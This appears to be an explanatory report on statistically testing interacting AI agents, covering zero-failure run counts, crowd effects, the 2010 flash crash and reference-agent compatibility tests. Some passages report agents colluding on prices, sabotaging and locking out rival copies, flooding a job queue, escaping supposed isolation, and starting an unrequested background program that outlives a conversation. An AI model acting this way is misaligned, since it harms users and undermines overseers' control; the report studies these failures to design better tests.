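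Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove that a treatment never causes the effect. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In tests of booking agents, looking thoroughly for failures includes checking both calendars after every run.

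For small samples, the tester should solve the equation exactly. One clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Microsoft's reported percentages for first proposals are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 choices. GPT-4o's 100% would then be 15 out of 15, which is compatible with a long-run rate as low as 82%.

The exact number of clean runs needed to show that a failure rate is below *p* is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. The last column shows this number multiplied by 190, the number of pairs among twenty agents.

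| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for one pair | Clean runs for 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5,510 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 56,810 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 569,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,691,640 |

The test environment largely determines which of these rows a tester has time for. A simulator that plays one encounter a second completes 2,995 runs in 50 minutes. Two real robots in a warehouse, at ten minutes a run, need three weeks of running around the clock. If the same two robots meet five times a day in a public trial, they need about 20 months. Testing all 190 pairs in the warehouse, one run at a time, would take nearly 11 years.

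"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 independent runs would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agents are safe.

#### What to do when a run fails

That calculation holds only if no run fails. If the developer repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again from zero. If nobody changes the agent, the failure stays in the count, and the tester can't discard it by starting a new series. A plan that permits one failure needs about 4,740 runs to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. The tester has to choose between the two plans before starting, because switching to the second plan after a failure gives a bad pair of agents another chance to pass.

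The stricter plan will also reject many good pairs. A pair that fails once in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. If all 190 pairs were that good, about 49 would record a failure. To pass reliably, a developer needs either an agent that fails much less often than the limit allows or a plan with more runs that tolerates a few failures.

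#### From the simulator to the street

The limit applies only to the environment in which the runs took place. *Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use, with a larger factor when the tester has less confidence in the simulation. With a factor of five, a tester who wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in real use has to show at most 1 in 5,000 in simulation, which takes about 15,000 runs without a failure.

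The tester should multiply the upper limit, not the observed rate, because multiplying an observed rate of zero by five still gives zero. Choosing the factor also takes judgement, and no factor can correct for a simulation in which the failure is impossible. If nobody in the simulated salon ever cancels during a call, even a million runs won't show what the agents do when someone does.

### Testing many pairs at once

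With 190 pairs being tested, some bad ones will probably pass by luck. Suppose 20 of the pairs have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters and so shouldn't pass. Each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. On average one of the 20 will pass, and if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The pairs that pass by luck will mostly be borderline, because a pair that fails at twice that rate has only about a 0.25% chance of passing.

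A tester who wants 95% confidence in all 190 limits together can divide the permitted 5% equally among the pairs, so that each pair has at most a 0.05/190 chance, about 0.026%, of passing wrongly. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical trials, discusses a version of the zero-failure limit that works at any confidence level. Under that version, each pair needs 8,239 runs without a failure, for a total of 1,565,410, nearly three times as many as before.

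Testers can avoid most of these runs for obviously bad pairs by first testing every pair 29 times, which takes 5,510 runs in total. A pair that fails at least one time in ten has at most a 5% chance of passing all 29. Developers can fix the pairs that fail before the longer series begins.

A tester who only needs the failure rate of the market as a whole can use far fewer runs. The tester can draw encounters at random in the proportions in which the agents really meet, and 2,995 encounters without a failure show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fails. But the tester learns little about uncommon pairs this way. If encounters between two makes of robot were 0.5% of the total, they could fail one time in five and raise the overall rate by only 1 in 1,000. If both makes operated on only one street, people living there would regularly see robots stuck.

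### Making rare events happen on purpose

Finding rare failures by repeating ordinary encounters takes many runs. *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends stressing the agents instead, and Reid and colleagues list faults that a tester can introduce, including late replies, garbled messages and tools that give contradictory results. The tester then watches whether the agents recover or make the problem worse.

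Forcing a rare fault to occur can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the salon's calendar fails to respond in 1 call out of 200. In 2,995 ordinary runs, this would happen about 15 times. The tester can instead make the calendar fail in every run. If the agents handle the fault correctly in all of 14 such runs, the tester can be 95% confident that they mishandle fewer than one in five of these faults. Since the fault occurs in 1 call out of 200, it would then cause failures in fewer than 1 call in 1,000.

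Using so few runs depends on knowing how often the calendar really fails. If the true figure is 1 call in 20, the same fourteen runs support a limit of only 1 in 100. These runs also don't test any other cause of failure, so the tester needs a separate series for each fault and will still miss faults nobody has thought of.

### When runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. If one run influences another, or if many runs succeed for the same reason, the tester has less evidence than the same number of independent runs would provide.

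Memory is the most obvious problem. An assistant that remembers earlier calls may learn in the first few that a particular booking agent always waits for the caller to confirm. It then uses that lesson in the next 2,990 calls, although a new customer's assistant wouldn't have it. Erasing the memory before each run restores independence. But if the product keeps its memory in real use, the tester also needs to try long sequences of calls, counting each sequence as one run.

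The environment can also carry changes from one run to the next. If the first run leaves a booking in the salon's calendar, the second run starts with one fewer slot. Simultaneous runs can interfere in the same way when they share a calendar. The tester has to restore the calendars after every run and give simultaneous runs separate copies. Agents may also affect one another directly, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found when supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages.

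Purchases within one simulated market are not independent, because the customers deal with the same businesses. Five runs of a market with 100 customers produce up to 500 purchases, but if a failure affects the whole market, they may be closer to five independent observations than to 500.

Repeating the same few situations has a similar effect. Suppose a tester spreads 2,995 runs over 30 written scenarios, and the agents always do the same thing in the same scenario. The tester then has only 30 observations, and the limit is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. Even those 30 are useful only if they fairly represent the situations the agents will meet. Varying the path width or the customer's request in every run provides more evidence than replaying the same scenario.

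Pairs that share a model can have related results. If ten assistants use the same language model, one flaw in that model can make all ten fail in the same unusual situation. Clean results for nine of them are therefore weaker evidence about the market than clean results for nine assistants with different models. The stricter plan of 8,239 runs for each pair assumes that the runs within each pair are independent. It is still valid when pairs share a model, because dividing the 5% among the pairs doesn't require their results to be independent of each other.

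The company that supplies a model can also change it partway through a series of runs, or its servers can slow down for an afternoon. The tester should spread the runs for each pair of agents over several days and record when each run took place. If a pair fails six times in 3,000 runs, all within the same hour, the failures probably have a common cause, and the tester should look for it before calculating a failure rate.

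## Failures that appear only among many agents

A population effect is a failure that appears only when many agents act at once, so agents can pass every test in pairs and still fail in a larger group. The jam of Coco robots in Chicago may have been an example.

Testing each pair of agents more times doesn't reveal failures that appear only among many agents. For example, a tester who has run 3,000 successful calls between one assistant and one booking agent still doesn't know what happens when 200 assistants call at once.

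### Two hundred assistants and one calendar

Suppose a salon releases next month's appointments at nine o'clock, and copies of the same customer assistant all immediately request the earliest one. The calendar accepts one request and rejects the rest, so the remaining copies all request the next slot at the same time. This repeats until every customer has an appointment.

With *n* assistants, there are *n* requests in the first round, *n* − 1 in the second, and so on down to one. The total is

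*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

| Assistants | Total requests | Requests per booking | Rounds until the last booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 210 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 100.5 | 200 |

In a test with two assistants, one gets a slot on its first request and the other on its second, a result that would pass any reasonable acceptance criterion. With 200 assistants, a booking takes about 100 requests on average. If each round takes three seconds, the last customer waits ten minutes. Testing all the pairs among the 200 wouldn't reveal this delay, because every pair consists of two copies of the same assistant.

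The failure can also be sudden. Suppose the calendar software can handle 100 requests at once but answers none of them if more arrive. If 100 assistants send requests at the same time, they all get appointments. Adding one more assistant increases the load by only 1%, but every request then fails, and the requests keep failing because all 101 assistants retry at the same time.

The 20,100 requests are partly due to the number of assistants, but most come from the assistants doing the same thing at the same time. If each of the 200 chose at random among 200 free slots, about 127 would get one in the first round, and the whole group would finish after a little over 300 requests. However, some customers who wanted an early appointment would get one at the end of the month.

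### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments in which agents shared a queue, a market or a codebase. All the agents ran on Anthropic's own Claude models.

In the experiment most like the retry example, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote small programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, which is more than 20,000 requests for each accepted job. Asking often makes sense for any one agent competing for a place, but the advantage disappears once all the others do it too. These figures come from a single run, so they show that agents can flood a queue, but not how often they do or how many agents it takes.

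#### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic also had groups of agents build a text-based fantasy game together for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game, which then had to be merged into the main version. The researchers varied the model and the group size, from 10 to 80 agents.

The share of proposed changes that ended up in the game fell as the groups grew, but much more for some models than for others.

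| Model | Merged changes | How the agents divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Share fell steeply; 80 agents proposed 876 changes and completed few | Worked on the same files, with conflicting changes |
| Opus 4.6 | Share fell steeply; 80 agents proposed 980 changes and completed few | Worked on the same files, with conflicting changes |
| Opus 4.8 | Most merged | Mostly kept to their own files |
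| Mythos Preview | Most merged | Mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Shared files more than the other newer models |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by not editing each other's files, and all the groups produced bad games. A tester who measured only merged changes would wrongly conclude that these newer models had learned to work together. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

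Some problems arose because agents made the same choices. In an early version, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could message each other.

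Groups can also make worse decisions than a single agent with the same information. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that supported the right one were split among them. With most models, groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 attempts, while Mythos 5 groups did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

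#### Sellers that matched prices

In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price for it. Each had to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call a Bertrand game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is barely above cost.

The agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

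Anthropic calls both results collusion, but equal prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs who compete hard should also end up at the same price. The tester has to compare price with cost. If the wholesale price is 10, eight sellers all charging 10.01 are competing, but if they all charge 15, they probably aren't.

Two sellers can also fix prices, so this failure doesn't strictly require many agents. But adding sellers normally makes it harder to keep prices high, so a tester can start with two and add one at a time to see whether the price falls. If it is still 15 with eight sellers, buyers are overpaying.

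#### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model, observing each run for four hours. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They then sabotaged each other's work and in many runs locked each other out of the shared machine.

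Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, and as a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) puts the share that ended by force at about 60% for those two models. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

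The 98% includes some runs in which one agent locked the others out before reversing course. In several others, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in the Rust language proposed this partly because it expected to win. The other two conceded, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users then didn't get what they had asked for. A test that counts every truce as a pass will miss these failures.

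According to the commentary, the researchers deliberately set up the conflict and gave the agents the power to lock each other out. The percentages therefore describe how such conflicts end but don't measure how often they would arise in ordinary use.

#### What these results can say about other crowds

All the agents were Claude models, so these experiments are evidence about how the number and similarity of agents matter, but not about mixing agents from different developers. Only the game results above compare groups of different sizes, so in the other experiments it's hard to tell how much of the trouble came from having more agents.

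Large groups don't always fail. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, and they found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group processed about four times as much text and could look in more places, but its size did no obvious harm. One agent missing a flaw didn't spoil another agent's work.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents had general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the coding company Cursor's old group of agents got bogged down in conflicting changes when it tried to rebuild a database program, while every version of its new group passed all the tests. Cursor had built its own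 system for tracking changes and had a neutral agent resolve conflicts.

In these successful cases, one organisation chose the goal and designed the environment to suit the group. Assistants competing for the same Friday appointment, by contrast, have different users and no shared database. A test result for a group of agents may therefore not hold if their environment changes.

### The flash crash of 2010

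Trading programs are much simpler than today's agents, but they have been interacting in large numbers for longer. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators investigated, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' report at length.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

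Under that rule, other traders could speed up the selling even if they didn't intend to hold what they bought for long. For example, if they traded 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If they then passed the same contracts among themselves and the volume doubled, the program would try to sell 18,000.

During the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, passed contracts around. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the worst 14 seconds. These traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to extracts from the report in Mother Jones (2010).

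An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its starting level. But the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it, second by second, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A tester who had studied these programs on an ordinary day would have seen the same pattern and had little reason to expect a crash. The limit that mattered was the combined capacity of the traders who bought and resold within the day. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

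The programs weren't solely responsible. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and that bad economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous all day. Still, the crash shows that a population effect doesn't require identical copies. It was enough that competing firms' programs all tended to avoid holding large positions for long.

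### An exchange that lasted at least nine days

Some failures need only a few agents but take a long time to appear. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and a memory, then had 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, though the researcher owned neither agent. The agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days.

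The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. That is fewer than 300 an hour, so an owner who watched only for spikes in cost might never notice it. A limit of 30 turns would easily have caught it, but a five-minute test would have missed it because each reply was a reasonable answer to the message before it.

The agents also moved on to work nobody had asked for. They designed rules for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely. Ending the conversation might not have stopped that program, so testers need to check what is still running after the agents stop talking.

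This loop needed only two agents, both using the same model, Kimi K2.5, but the researcher had given them instructions that encouraged it. In an earlier attempt without those instructions, the two agents ended a confused exchange on their own after about six minutes. Before that, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages in a seemingly endless conversation. A tester should check the log for human messages before reporting a loop.

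### Would a more varied crowd do better?

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than the ones it tested, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. This is a serious objection to tests with copies, and in the retry example variety does greatly reduce the number of requests. Suppose the 200 assistants come from five makes, with 40 copies of each, and the assistants of each make pick a different day of the week. Each assistant then competes only with copies of itself, and the total falls from 20,100 requests to 5 × 820 = 4,100.

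Variety helps less when one make dominates. If the five makes have 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the market, the total is 7,200 requests, and the largest make accounts for 5,050 of them. Adding more assistants can also cancel the benefit. With 2,000 assistants divided equally among the five makes, the total is 401,000 requests.

Assistants from different developers may still make the same choice. If all the customers want the earliest appointment, all 200 assistants will ask for it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents often share surroundings, such as a popular website, and that something harmful there could affect many of them at once. How far such failures would spread between different models is still uncertain.

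Some real crowds of agents consist of copies of the same agent. A popular assistant may have thousands of users in one city, and all the robots in the Chicago jam belonged to one company. For these products, a test with copies is close to real use.

Copies of GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, can get in each other's way, as copies of Claude models do. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol never built much of a civilisation in a recent experiment in the game. At one point, four of them spent 11 minutes appointing someone to use a single piece of fertiliser.

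In another game, ten GPT agents played against ten copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and a fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents worked out the cause and shared workarounds, while several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In a mixed group, such a fault might stop only some of the agents. But the report describes only one incident in one game, and the two kinds of agent were on opposing teams.

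Mixing different agents can also cause failures that don't occur among copies of one agent. For example, two makes of robot that meet on a pavement might both swerve towards the same side. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* says that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models to work with other agents, and raises the question of what will happen when these models meet agents that aren't their peers. An agent used to helpful partners might trust a stranger too readily. Tests with copies can't show whether it would, so testers have to vary the mix of agents as well as the number.

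### How to test a crowd

A developer can begin by testing copies of its own agent together, which requires no help from rivals. The test should run in a simulation or a sandbox, because 200 test assistants calling a real salon could cause the outage the test is meant to detect.

#### Increase the number first

The tester runs 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of the assistant and keeps everything else the same. In the retry example, these groups send 15, 55, 210 and 820 requests. Doubling the number of assistants doubles the bookings but nearly quadruples the requests, so the tester can see the problem long before there are 200 assistants.

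However, a tester can't find a sudden limit from a smooth curve. The calendar that fails at 101 requests works perfectly with 40 assistants. If a salon expects at most 80 assistants at once, the tester might test with up to 160.

The tester also has to decide how many appointments to provide. If 200 assistants compete for 20 slots, 180 customers won't get an appointment, however well the assistants behave. One series of runs should provide a slot for every assistant, so that shortage can't explain a failure. Another should use the salon's real number of slots, since agents may behave differently when slots are scarce.

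If the assistants call at random times during the day, they may rarely compete, so the tester should also start them all at once. This might happen when a salon releases new appointments or its calendar comes back after a fault.

#### Then change the mix

Next, the tester keeps the total number of agents fixed and replaces some of the copies with agents of another make. A pavement test might begin with 40 robots of make A, then use 30 of A and 10 of B, and then 20 of each. If the tester instead added 10 of make B to the original 40 and the robots jammed, either the new make or the larger crowd could be responsible.

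Groups with only a few robots of a new make are also worth testing. A single robot that edges forward whenever others stop might have no effect in a group of 40, or it might block the path for all of them.

#### Let some runs go on for a long time

At least a few runs should last as long as the agents would normally operate without a restart. If a salon leaves its booking agent on for a month, a ten-minute test can't show whether old conversations or background programs pile up. The tester can speed up the simulated clock between appointments, but long runs are still slow because the language models take time to answer.

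The tester still needs several runs of each crowd, since bookings in one shared market are not independent.

#### Measure totals

Results for individual agents can look fine while their combined effect is unacceptable. Suppose 40 delivery robots each wait 30 seconds an hour at the same corner. No delivery is noticeably late, but if the robots block the corner one after another, nobody else can use it for 20 minutes of every hour.

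| Total to measure | Compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per completed booking | The same figure for two agents | It rises as agents join |
| Average price | The sellers' cost | It stays high as sellers join |
| Minutes per hour that a path is blocked | The number of robots | It grows faster than the number of robots |
| Longest wait for any customer | The average wait | A few customers wait far longer than the rest |
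| Conversations and programs still running at the end | The number of unfinished tasks | Activity continues after the tasks are done |

As with a pair, the tester should set the limits before the first run. A developer might allow at most three requests per booking for any group of up to 200 assistants. In the retry example, five assistants would just meet that limit, with 15 requests for five bookings, and six would exceed it, with 21 requests for six bookings.

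If the real system has a safeguard, such as a limit of one request per second for each caller, the tester should run the crowd with and without it. If two hundred assistants finish smoothly with the limit on but overload the calendar with it off, the developer knows that its agent depends on a limit the salon could remove.

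## Testing against reference agents when rivals' agents are not available

To test a mixed group, or even a mixed pair, a developer needs agents built by other companies, and rivals have little reason to share them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents and found that 23 were fully closed products. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

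Developers can sometimes test with a rival's closed agent. For example, the developer of a customer's assistant can have it phone a salon that uses a rival's booking agent. But the developer can't make 3,000 such calls without tying up the salon's line, and it can't rerun a call with one detail changed or read the booking agent's log. It also can't test with an agent that a company won't launch until next year.

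### One set of reference agents for every developer

Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich propose that a regulator publish a set of reference agents, called the seed. Each developer tests its agent with the reference agents and with copies of the agent itself, so it never needs a rival's agent. The test is meant to be strict enough that any agents that pass it will also work with each other, even though they have not been tested together.

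The regulator might choose agents that are already in use, or build new ones that follow the conventions it wants developers to adopt. Developers need to be able to run the reference agents but don't need to see how they work, because the method uses only what happens when agents interact.

Testing against reference agents would greatly reduce the number of tests. With three reference agents, twenty developers would run 60 pairings instead of 190, in addition to the 20 self-pairings. A twenty-first developer would add three pairings and a self-pairing, and the other twenty would not have to repeat any tests.

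The proposal keeps Li and colleagues' strict standard for a *compatible* set, in which every arrangement of the members has to be acceptable, and adds two definitions:

- An agent is *seed-compatible* if it forms a compatible set together with the reference agents.
- An agent is *future-proof* if it can join any compatible set that contains the reference agents, and the set stays compatible.

Seed-compatibility is too weak a pass mark, because two agents that each work with the reference agent can still fail with each other. Suppose the reference robot watches which side of the pavement an oncoming robot takes and uses the other side. When it meets a copy of itself, each waits for a random time before choosing. A robot that always keeps left gets past the reference robot, and so does one that always keeps right, but these two block each other when they meet.

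Future-proof agents don't have this problem. If one joins the reference agents, the enlarged set is compatible by definition. That set still contains the reference agents, so more future-proof agents can join it one at a time. But it is hard to find out whether an agent is future-proof without access to the agents it might meet.

### Points that are too far apart

In Li and colleagues' simplest example, the agents are points in a plane. Each developer places one point, and a set of points is compatible if no two are more than a fixed distance apart, say 10 metres.

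With one reference point, a developer can pass by placing its own point within 10 metres of the reference. If one developer chooses a spot 8 metres to the west and another chooses one 8 metres to the east, both pass, but their points are 16 metres apart.

Only the reference point itself is future-proof. Even a point 1 metre east of it can fail, because a rival could pass with a point 10 metres west of it, and the two points would be 11 metres apart.

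Now suppose the regulator adds a second reference point, 10 metres from the first. A new point has to be within 10 metres of both, so fewer places pass. This rules out many of the distant points that a developer had to worry about, and a small area between the two reference points becomes future-proof. If a third reference point completes an equilateral triangle, any two points that are within 10 metres of all three corners are also within 10 metres of each other, so every point that passes is future-proof.

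| Reference points | Area in which a point passes | Area in which a point is future-proof |
|---|---|---|
| One | 314 m² | 0 m² (only the reference point itself) |
| Two, 10 m apart | 123 m² | 18 m² |
| Three, at the corners of a triangle with 10 m sides | 70 m² | 70 m² |

### Cars that stop safely behind the reference but not behind each other

Li and colleagues also apply their definitions to cars following one another in a single lane. All the cars drive at the same speed with the same gap between them. The leading car suddenly brakes, and the group fails if any car runs into the one ahead. The cars differ only in how hard they brake and how long they take to react.

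A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

*h* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*),

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate.

Suppose the cars drive at 10 metres per second, 10 metres apart. The reference car, R, brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second, so it stops in 5 + 10 = 15 metres. Cars X and Y, built by two different companies, each take one second to react. X brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 10 + 10 = 20 metres. Y brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 10 + 6.25 = 16.25 metres.

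A following car can stop within the 10-metre gap plus the distance the leader covers while braking. The leader's reaction time doesn't matter, because the follower starts to react only when the leader starts to brake. When X follows R, for example, it has 10 + 10 = 20 metres, exactly what it needs. The table shows how many metres remain between the two cars when both have stopped.

| Leading car | R follows | X follows | Y follows |
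|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| X | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Y | 1.25 | −3.75 | 0 |

A zero means that the bumpers just meet, which the model counts as safe. X and Y therefore both pass with R, whether they are in front of it or behind it, and each passes with a copy of itself. But when X follows Y, X needs 20 metres and has only 16.25, so it runs into Y.

Neither company could have seen this collision in its own tests, because X's developer never tested X behind a car that brakes as hard as Y, and Y's developer never tested Y in front of a car that takes as long to stop as X. The collision would happen even without the zeros in the table. If both cars reacted in 0.9 seconds, every test with R or with a copy would leave a gap of at least a metre, but X would still need another 2.75 metres to stop behind Y without hitting it.

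#### Which cars are future-proof?

For this model, Li and colleagues derive a formula for the future-proof cars. It requires a limit on how hard any car could ever brake, which here is 8 m/s². A car is future-proof if it meets both of these conditions:

*b* ≤ *B* and *h* ≤ max(*H*, *g* + *v*²/(2*b*ₘₐₓ)).

*B* is the hardest braking rate among the reference cars, *H* is their longest stopping distance, *g* is the gap and *b*ₘₐₓ is the limit. If R is the only reference car, *B* is 5 m/s² and *H* is 15 metres. The last term is 10 + 100/16 = 16.25. A future-proof car therefore brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and stops within 16.25 metres.

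Neither car satisfies the formula. X brakes gently enough but takes 20 metres to stop, and Y stops in exactly 16.25 metres but brakes too hard.

The test rejects both X and Y, even though keeping either one off the road would prevent the collision. The two developers test separately, and neither knows whether the other exists. To admit X, a tester would have to be sure that nobody would ever bring a car like Y, and vice versa.

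A third car, Z, brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and stops in 16 metres. It meets both conditions because it stops behind Y with 25 centimetres to spare and brakes gently enough for X to follow it without a collision.

#### Measuring distances instead of recording a pass

Z's developer can establish that the car is future-proof by testing it with R alone, as long as the test measures distances. There are two requirements:

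- When R follows the new car, at least 5 metres must remain. That is the distance that remains when R follows a copy of itself, and less would mean that the new car brakes harder than R.
- When the new car follows R, at least 3.75 metres must remain. A car braking at 8 m/s² covers 3.75 metres less than R while braking, so the new car needs that much in reserve.

Z passes because it leaves 5 and 4 metres. X fails because it leaves no space behind R, and Y fails because it leaves R only 1.25 metres. These requirements give the same result as the formula for every possible car in the model, even though the developer never sees X or Y.

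Suppose the test records only whether there was a collision. X, Y and Z then have identical clean records, so any rule based on those records must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them puts X behind Y. A sound test, one that never admits an agent that isn't future-proof, must therefore reject Z too.

Li and colleagues define a test's testing loss as the future-proof agents it rejects. In this example, a test that measures distances has zero loss, but one that records only pass or fail rejects every future-proof car. Even after thousands of careful pass-or-fail tests, a developer may be unable to prove that its car is future-proof, because the results leave out the information that separates Z from X.

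#### Adding a car to the reference

The regulator could also add X to the reference, because X and R are compatible, or it could add Y. It can't add both, because the reference agents must be compatible with each other.

| Reference cars | Which of X, Y and Z pass | Which of them are future-proof |
|---|---|---|
| R | X, Y and Z | Z |
| R and X | X and Z | X and Z |
| R and Y | Y and Z | Y and Z |

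With R and X, no car may brake harder than 5 m/s², and cars can take up to 20 metres to stop. With R and Y, cars may brake at up to 8 m/s² but must stop within 16.25 metres. In both cases, every car that passes is future-proof, so recording collisions is now enough.

The model doesn't show which of these the regulator should choose, because it counts only collisions between cars in the lane. Once braking, Y stops in 6.25 metres and X in 10, a difference that could matter to a pedestrian who steps into the road. A regulator that adds X to the reference keeps hard-braking cars off the road to protect the slow-stopping cars behind them.

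### Why a larger reference admits more future-proof agents

Maximal compatible sets explain why making a test harder to pass can increase the number of agents that are safe to admit. A compatible set is maximal if adding any other agent would make it incompatible. Cars that differ only in the side they drive on form two maximal sets, one for the left and one for the right.

An agent passes with the reference if it belongs to at least one maximal set that contains the reference agents, and it is future-proof if it belongs to every such set. If one of these sets excludes the agent, adding it would make the set incompatible, so the agent isn't future-proof. If the agent is in all of them, it can join any compatible group that contains the reference agents, because every such group is part of a maximal set that already includes the agent.

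Adding a reference agent rules out every maximal set that doesn't contain it. With fewer sets left, fewer agents belong to at least one of them, but it is easier for an agent to belong to all of them. When only one set is left, the agents that pass are the same as the future-proof agents.

Each maximal set usually represents a convention. A small reference leaves several conventions open, so a future-proof agent has to handle all of them. A larger reference commits everyone to one convention, so an agent only needs to be able to follow that one.

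### Yielding rules in a warehouse

The second case study is closer to delivery robots on a pavement. Li and colleagues simulated robots that cross a warehouse divided into square cells. All the robots plan their routes the same way, but each make has its own yielding zone, a subset of eight nearby cells. A robot stops if another robot that is still on its way is in one of the cells in its zone. Each of the eight cells can be in the zone or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible yielding rules.

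A robot that stops waits for one, two or three time steps, chosen at random, and then moves to a free cell, which helps break deadlocks. The researchers ran groups of four, five or six robots through 360 sets of starting points and destinations on three maps with corridors. A group failed if two robots collided or if any robot took more than ten times as long as the longest route should need.

Only 38 of the 256 rules worked with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 yield to robots on the left, 16 yield to robots on the right and four yield to both. A robot that yields only to robots on the left will collide with one that yields only to robots on the right. The 38 rules make 703 pairs of different rules, and 288 of those pairs (41%) fail for this reason, even though each rule works with copies of itself.

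Many other pairs fail too. The 38 rules form 96 maximal compatible sets. Most contain only two rules, and the largest contains five. If six companies each chose a different rule that worked in their own warehouse tests, the six makes could not all share a building safely.

These results are for very simple robots, and the simulations can only approximate the definition of compatibility, which covers groups of any size. Li and colleagues note that the random waiting times may change some results, though not the collisions between left-yielding and right-yielding robots. Real robots can also do more than stop and wait. But the simulated robots differ only in which nearby cells make them stop, and this difference is enough to make most combinations fail.

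#### Choosing between rule 1 and rule 2

The researchers number the rules in the set of five from 1 to 5. Suppose the regulator starts with rule 5 as its only reference agent. Rule 5 belongs to six maximal sets, which together contain nine rules. All nine pass, but the six sets have only rule 5 in common, so no other rule is future-proof.

The regulator can now add another rule, and the result depends heavily on which one it picks.

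| Reference | Maximal sets that remain | Future-proof rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 5 |
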